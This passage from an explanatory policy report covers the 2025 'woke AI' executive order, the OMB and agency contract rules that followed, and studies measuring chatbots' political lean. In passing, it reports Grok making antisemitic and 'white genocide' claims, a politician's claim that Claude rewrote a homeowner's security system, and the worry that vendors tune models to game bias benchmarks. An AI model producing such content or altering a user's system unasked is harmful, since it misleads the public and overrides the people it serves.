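Rozado had suggested procurement standards and more disclosure in January 2025, and both are in the order. The documents that vendors can disclose overlap with what he wanted providers to publish, especially evaluations of a model's bias. He had also described the ideal AI as "purely truth-seeking" in his City Journal essay.

These similarities are weak evidence of influence. Musk had promoted Grok as a truth-seeker for years, so the term was already common among Trump's allies. Trump had also used federal spending this way in his first term, when he ordered agencies to review whether their advertising money went to platforms that allegedly censored speech. The 2025 order explicitly builds on his 2020 order about trustworthy AI in government.

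Rozado's recommendations differ substantially from the order. They don't single out DEI or any other ideology, and would apply equally to a model that leaned right. He wanted independent organizations to monitor models, but the order leaves the judgment to agencies. The order also omits interpretability, which he listed among his purchasing criteria. He favored a disclosure law for AI providers in general, which would reach further into the private market than anything Trump signed. The order goes further than he did on neutrality by making it a condition of sale, which he had been wary of mandating.

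### Rozado's comment on the order

Rozado later criticized the order in *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a funding proposal on Manifund written with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting. They wrote that initiatives like the order demand both neutrality and truth-seeking without explaining how to measure either or what to do when they conflict. They added that treating two views equally is inaccurate when one is wrong, as with the belief that the Earth is flat.

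They proposed to measure the two goals separately. Viewpoint preference (VP) is how far a model favors certain views, people or institutions, whether or not the facts support it. Epistemic integrity (EI) is how well it handles evidence, for example whether it judges a study by the same standard when the result helps the other side. They then define ideological bias (IB) as

$$IB = VP \times (1 - EI)$$

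In an invented example, two models have the same lean (VP = 0.6). The one that handles evidence well (EI = 0.9) gets a bias score of 0.06, while the one that handles it badly (EI = 0.2) gets 0.48. A model with no lean scores zero even if it handles evidence badly, so it could pass a neutrality test and still fail the order's truth-seeking principle.

The formula is weak on questions that evidence can't settle. A model with perfect epistemic integrity would score zero even if it always opposed the death penalty on moral grounds, which an agency might reasonably consider a breach of neutrality. But the proposal does address a gap in the order. In it, Rozado and Tetlock also criticize most studies in the field, including much of Rozado's own earlier work, for measuring only whether models favor one side, an approach they call the "least conclusive". Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025*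 (2025) announced $50,000 for the project.

Rozado was not prominent in coverage of the signing. In the Washington Post explainer *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means*, Oremus (2025) instead cited Fabio Motoki of the University of East Anglia, whose team had found that GPT-4's answers to political questionnaires were close to the average Democrat's. Motoki added that OpenAI's tools were closer to Republican views on some topics, such as American military supremacy. Michigan Public referred only to "some studies". A commentary in Rationale Magazine linked to two of Rozado's papers as evidence that most models lean left, but used them to argue against the order, saying that AI free of ideology is a fantasy.

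### Objections and replies

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the heads of several AI companies on the day of the signing and urged them to fight the order. In the letters, he called the effort "both factually baseless and patently unconstitutional" and argued that Republicans rely on anecdotes and mistake "fact-based outcomes" for bias (Office of Senator Markey, 2025).

Markey was right that the preamble relies on anecdotes. But his own evidence consisted of studies of social media moderation and a remark by Grok about its training, which is a poor source. He didn't address any of the research on chatbots' political lean. "Factually baseless" fairly describes the claim that companies are known to have deliberately slanted their chatbots against conservatives, but it is wrong about the lean itself, which Rozado and many others have found.

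#### The First Amendment

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, told Oremus that the order isn't neutral because it excludes left-leaning viewpoints but not right-leaning ones. The preamble does list critical race theory, "transgenderism" and systemic racism as concepts that DEI brings into AI, and it lists no right-wing counterparts. The binding principle is broader, since "dogmas such as DEI" could include right-wing dogmas, though agencies may not read it that way.

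Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw the order as a threat to withhold money from companies whose outputs the government dislikes. She told Roose in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* that this "seems like an unconstitutional act of jawboning". Jawboning means pressuring private companies to change speech that the government couldn't ban outright. The Brennan Center likewise argues in *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) that companies would have to conform to the administration's ideology.

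The main reply is that the government is acting as a customer. Jain himself accepted that it has some latitude to set standards for products it buys, if those standards relate to how it will use them. R Street, a free-market think tank, thought the order was unlikely to conflict with the First Amendment because it doesn't directly regulate how companies make or use LLMs. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, also concluded that the order is "likely constitutional", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order*.

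The order's legality depends largely on whether it affects speech beyond the contract. CDT pointed out that the Supreme Court doesn't let the government use its spending to control what contractors say outside the work it pays for. The order's text stays within that limit because only "the procured LLM" has to comply, and a company could sell agencies a separate version. In practice, though, a company might find it cheaper to change the model that everyone uses. Rufo hoped for something like this, writing that contracting requirements would "profoundly influence the future of artificial intelligence". Critics could cite his hopes as evidence of the order's purpose, although they aren't the government's legal position.

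#### Vagueness

Jain also told Roose that the standard was too vague for providers to meet. The order defines "agency", "agency head", "LLM" and "national security system", but not neutrality, ideology or partisanship. R Street warned that later administrations could reinterpret such terms to target different speech. Rumman Chowdhury, who used to head machine learning ethics at Twitter, gave Oremus the example of a chatbot that looks for a middle position on gun control. Its answer might seem liberal to a Texan, conservative to a New Yorker and radical to a French user.

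Even a clear standard could be hard to meet. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Roose that controlling a model's many subtle answers is a "leading-edge technical problem". Earlier in July, for example, Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "Mecha-Hitler" after xAI had instructed it not to worry about offending the politically correct.

Others found the text milder than its title. Neil Chilson of the right-leaning Abundance Institute had feared an overly prescriptive order, but after reading it he told Oremus that it would be "straightforward to comply with". Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI called the text "pretty reasonable" because it allows for technical difficulty and lets companies comply through disclosure. These provisions largely address the criticism that nobody could comply, but they do less to address the fear of selective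 enforcement, since agencies still decide what counts as neutral. Arnold thought the order would turn out fine if officials concentrated on the disclosures, but would set a bad precedent if they used it to apply ideological pressure.

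## Contract rules and new tests of bias, December 2025 to December 2026

The order left the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to decide what a vendor must show an agency before selling it an LLM. OMB set these requirements in Memorandum M-26-04, which it issued on December 11, 2025, under the title *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo relies almost entirely on documents that vendors supply. It also restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", so it names no particular ideology.

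### What the memo requires

The memo covers any LLM that an agency buys for any purpose, including one built into another product. It exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administrative work. Models under a free, open-source license are exempt too, but agencies should still check them before use.

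Agencies must request four things in every solicitation for an LLM. The first is an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product. The second is a model, system or data card, a summary that often covers how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored on benchmarks. The third is user guides or similar resources. The fourth is a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles, and a general inbox is enough. Large developers can usually meet these minimum requirements without much work because they already have similar documents.

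An agency that wants more assurance can also request the system prompts, the types of output that safety filters block, and information about the vendor's use of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). It can ask about training done outside the United States, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators, and the results of the vendor's bias evaluations. OMB suggests that chatbots for the public may call for this extra evidence. OMB expects truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

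Agencies should make these requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. The rules applied immediately to new solicitations. Agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable, and always before using an option to extend a contract. They had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give their own staff a way to report violations. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

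### A purchase at the Energy Department

The Energy Department issued its instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on May 8, 2026, about two months after OMB's deadline. They apply to purchases in which AI is a predominant function. For now they exclude management and operating contracts, the kind under which outside organizations run the national laboratories.

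Suppose the department wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions about home energy rebates. The contracting officer first records that the purchase involves AI. The office that wants the chatbot then prepares an impact assessment, rating the system as low, moderate or high impact and covering privacy, cybersecurity and the bias testing it needs. The chatbot probably wouldn't be high impact, because it doesn't decide who gets a rebate. A high-impact system would need written agreement from the department's chief AI officer.

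The solicitation sets minimum accuracy levels and requires a plan for testing and reducing bias. The winning contractor accepts a clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles". The chatbot must undergo validation testing for accuracy, bias and security before it goes live. The contractor must verify its compliance again every year.

If the department finds a material violation, it can notify the contractor in writing and set a deadline for correcting the problem at the contractor's expense. If the contractor misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the chatbot's functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluations or end the contract.

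The department's clause also defines neutrality more strictly than the order does. A system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, and the clause doesn't mention intent. A developer whose chatbot leans left by accident probably complies with the order but could violate the clause. The clause's standard is much closer to what Rozado measured, since he also tested what models write by default. If the lean is as widespread as he and others have found, few vendors may be able to meet this standard on political topics, though a chatbot about rebates would seldom have to discuss politics.

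### Do vendors have to measure political bias?

OMB's memo allows agencies to request bias evaluations as extra evidence, but it doesn't order vendors to carry any out. The minimum evidence includes model cards, which OMB doesn't require to contain a bias score. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* therefore overstated the requirements when it reported that OMB was directing vendors to "measure and disclose political bias".

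An agency can make this option mandatory, however, and the Energy Department did. Its contractors must "conduct and periodically update" evaluations designed to detect ideological bias. The memo alone doesn't require this of vendors selling to other agencies.

OMB requires no particular test, sets no passing score and doesn't provide for an independent assessor. Its only example of a method is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". In a typical prompt-pair test, the evaluator makes the same request from two sides, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and one against them, and compares how well the model handles each. The Department of Energy mentions "independent testing" in its guidance to staff, but its contract clause assigns the evaluations to the contractor and sets no passing score for bias.

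A vendor could probably submit any of Rozado's four methods as a bias evaluation, because OMB lets vendors choose their methodology as long as they disclose it. But a good result wouldn't show that a model complies. His methods don't test whether answers are true, and his combined ranking only compares models with one another, so it can't be used to set a passing score. The project he later proposed with Tetlock is closer to OMB's example of a prompt-pair test, because it would check whether a model treats both sides' evidence alike.

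### Should vendors evaluate themselves?

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, thinks the memo leaves too much to vendors. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), she argues that the government can't "outsource its testing and evaluation to the very parties who benefit". Companies can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, and OMB sets no minimum level of detail for the documents. For example, she notes that xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". She adds that an earlier OMB memo on buying AI required independent evaluation, which this one doesn't mention.

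Hickok also objects that user complaints go to the vendor, which decides whether to do anything. This is only partly right, because the memo also tells agencies to create a reporting process for their own staff. It guarantees nothing similar for members of the public who use an agency's chatbot.

Companies don't always score highest on their own tests. In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% and Grok 4 scored 96%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.1 at 95%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic also published the test for others to check. But on a second measure in the same evaluation, how often a model acknowledged opposing viewpoints, Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 46% and Grok 4 scored 34%. A vendor allowed to choose which measure it submits could therefore pick the one on which its model does best.

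One argument for a light rule is that many companies selling AI to the government didn't build the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry group, said such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality", as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. They can at least pass on what the developer tells them. A disclosure rule also reduces the need for officials to decide what a neutral answer is, which was Rozado's main worry about a mandate.

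Disclosure does little good, though, if nobody compares the documents, and OMB doesn't require agencies to publish them. If agencies did, outside researchers could check the vendors' claims, which would address much of Hickok's objection without requiring the government to define neutrality.

### Enforcement

The order and the memo were both still in force in the fall of 2026. The memo will lapse on December 11, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

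Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". But Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had not yet imposed any. Her main example was Grok, which agencies kept using after a coalition that included her organization complained to OMB that it violated the order. The coalition cited Grok's output, which had included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust denial talking points.

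The complaint is a useful test of whether officials apply the principles evenly, because the failures it alleges are not left-wing. But the memo gave officials a reason to wait. OMB requires changes to existing contracts only where practicable or before an extension, and xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, at $0.42 per agency.

It is unclear whether any agency has refused or ended a contract under the order since March. Early in the year, the government had what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls a "very public breakup" with Anthropic. That would count as enforcement of the order only if the government had cited a violation of the two principles as the reason.

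### The General Services Administration's clause

In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that other agencies buy from, drafted its own AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft closely followed the order and again named DEI as an example of a dogma. It let the government test a contractor's system at any time, using its own benchmarks and without having to disclose them. A contractor that lost its contract for violating the principles would have to pay reasonable decommissioning costs.

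GSA issued a much milder final version in late September, after two rounds of public comment. It mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritizes accuracy and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty. GSA also capped their liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order.

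The government can still run automated assessments for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The clause took effect on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to its main catalog of standing contracts on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

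Government testing removes the conflict of interest that worries Hickok, but it brings back the problem of officials deciding what counts as ideological. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people" (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Secret benchmarks like those in the draft would be harder for vendors to game, but also harder to challenge.

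Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the principles, which she thought reflected how "unworkable" the requirement was. But GSA can't release agencies from the order, and its contractors must still explain on request how they test for compliance with the principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the final clause was less open to political abuse, but that an official could still use it to "force the hand of a vendor".

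### New tests of the models

Rozado's January 2026 study for the Manhattan Institute concerned how LLMs choose between people, and the year's most widely discussed test of their politics came from a newspaper. In June, Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported the Washington Post's results for models from several companies. The Post didn't use Rozado's methods. It drew its questions from research at Dartmouth and Stanford, apparently the work of Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. It queried the models without any personalization and limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

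OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and an exclusively right-leaning position once. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides more than 90% of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for three other models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side in 43% of its answers and both sides in the rest. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested but still gave exclusively left-leaning ones more often. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

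The results for Grok and Arya suggest that a model can lean left even when its company doesn't want it to. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their outputs. Rozado's experiments showed that fine-tuning can cheaply move a model to the right, so Gab may have done little to change Arya's underlying model, though this is a guess.

A critic on the forum LessWrong argued in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* that almost no real user asks for an answer to a contested question in 30 words of ninth-grade English. This is a fair objection to treating the percentages as typical of everyday use. But the word limit can't explain the whole result, because Gemini presented both sides under the same limit.

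Google also did better than OpenAI in the 2025 survey and in Anthropic's evaluation. However, the tests covered different versions of the models, and the Post's result is less independent of the survey because of the questions used. Rozado's January 2025 report, by contrast, had ranked two older Gemini models last.

Researchers in Denmark tested models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba in February and March 2026, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). They asked the models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate questionnaires from 2022 and 2026, and placed the answers on an economic left-right scale and a libertarian-authoritarian one. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice.

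### How politicians and advocates used the evidence

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, published a report that almost certainly relies on Rozado's work. It cites an evaluation of AI models on 11 political-orientation tests, including the Political Compass, Pew's typology quiz and Eysenck's test, and this design matches that of his 2024 study. The report also describes a late-2025 incident in which a Google model invented criminal allegations against Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Google then withdrew the model. This was a serious factual error, but one false answer about a Republican is weak evidence of a general political lean.

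In Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics*, Matthew Burtell of AFPI said "we found" a general ideological bias "across the spectrum" of models. At least some of that evidence was two-year-old research on models that companies had since replaced. AFPI wants companies to disclose how they design their systems, what values they prioritize and how they test for bias, a recommendation close to Rozado's own. Fox News describes the goal as informing the public without controlling what AI systems say.

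In a speech at Samford University in Alabama on December 1, 2026, Vice President JD Vance said the creators of nearly every powerful model were "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics", with "the possible exception of Elon Musk". He predicted that they would embed their worldview in every answer unless they were accountable to the American people. In the remarks published in webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026), he cited no study by Rozado or anyone else. His example was a claim that Claude had rewritten a homeowner's security system so that it couldn't report an intruder's race or gender.

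Rozado's studies support the premise that most chatbots lean left, but they don't show that the developers' politics are the cause. If an owner's views determined a model's politics, as Vance's explanation implies, Musk's Grok should lean right, but it leaned left in the Post's test. It did give more right-leaning answers than the other chatbots, so Musk's preferences may have had some effect. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, criticized Vance for exempting "the one guy who's been caught doing it".

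Vance's complaint about "every search, every chat" also covered the chatbots that private citizens use, while the order and the memo apply only to what agencies buy. He promised that no robot would take away Americans' right to speak freely, but in the published remarks he didn't propose a new law or rule.
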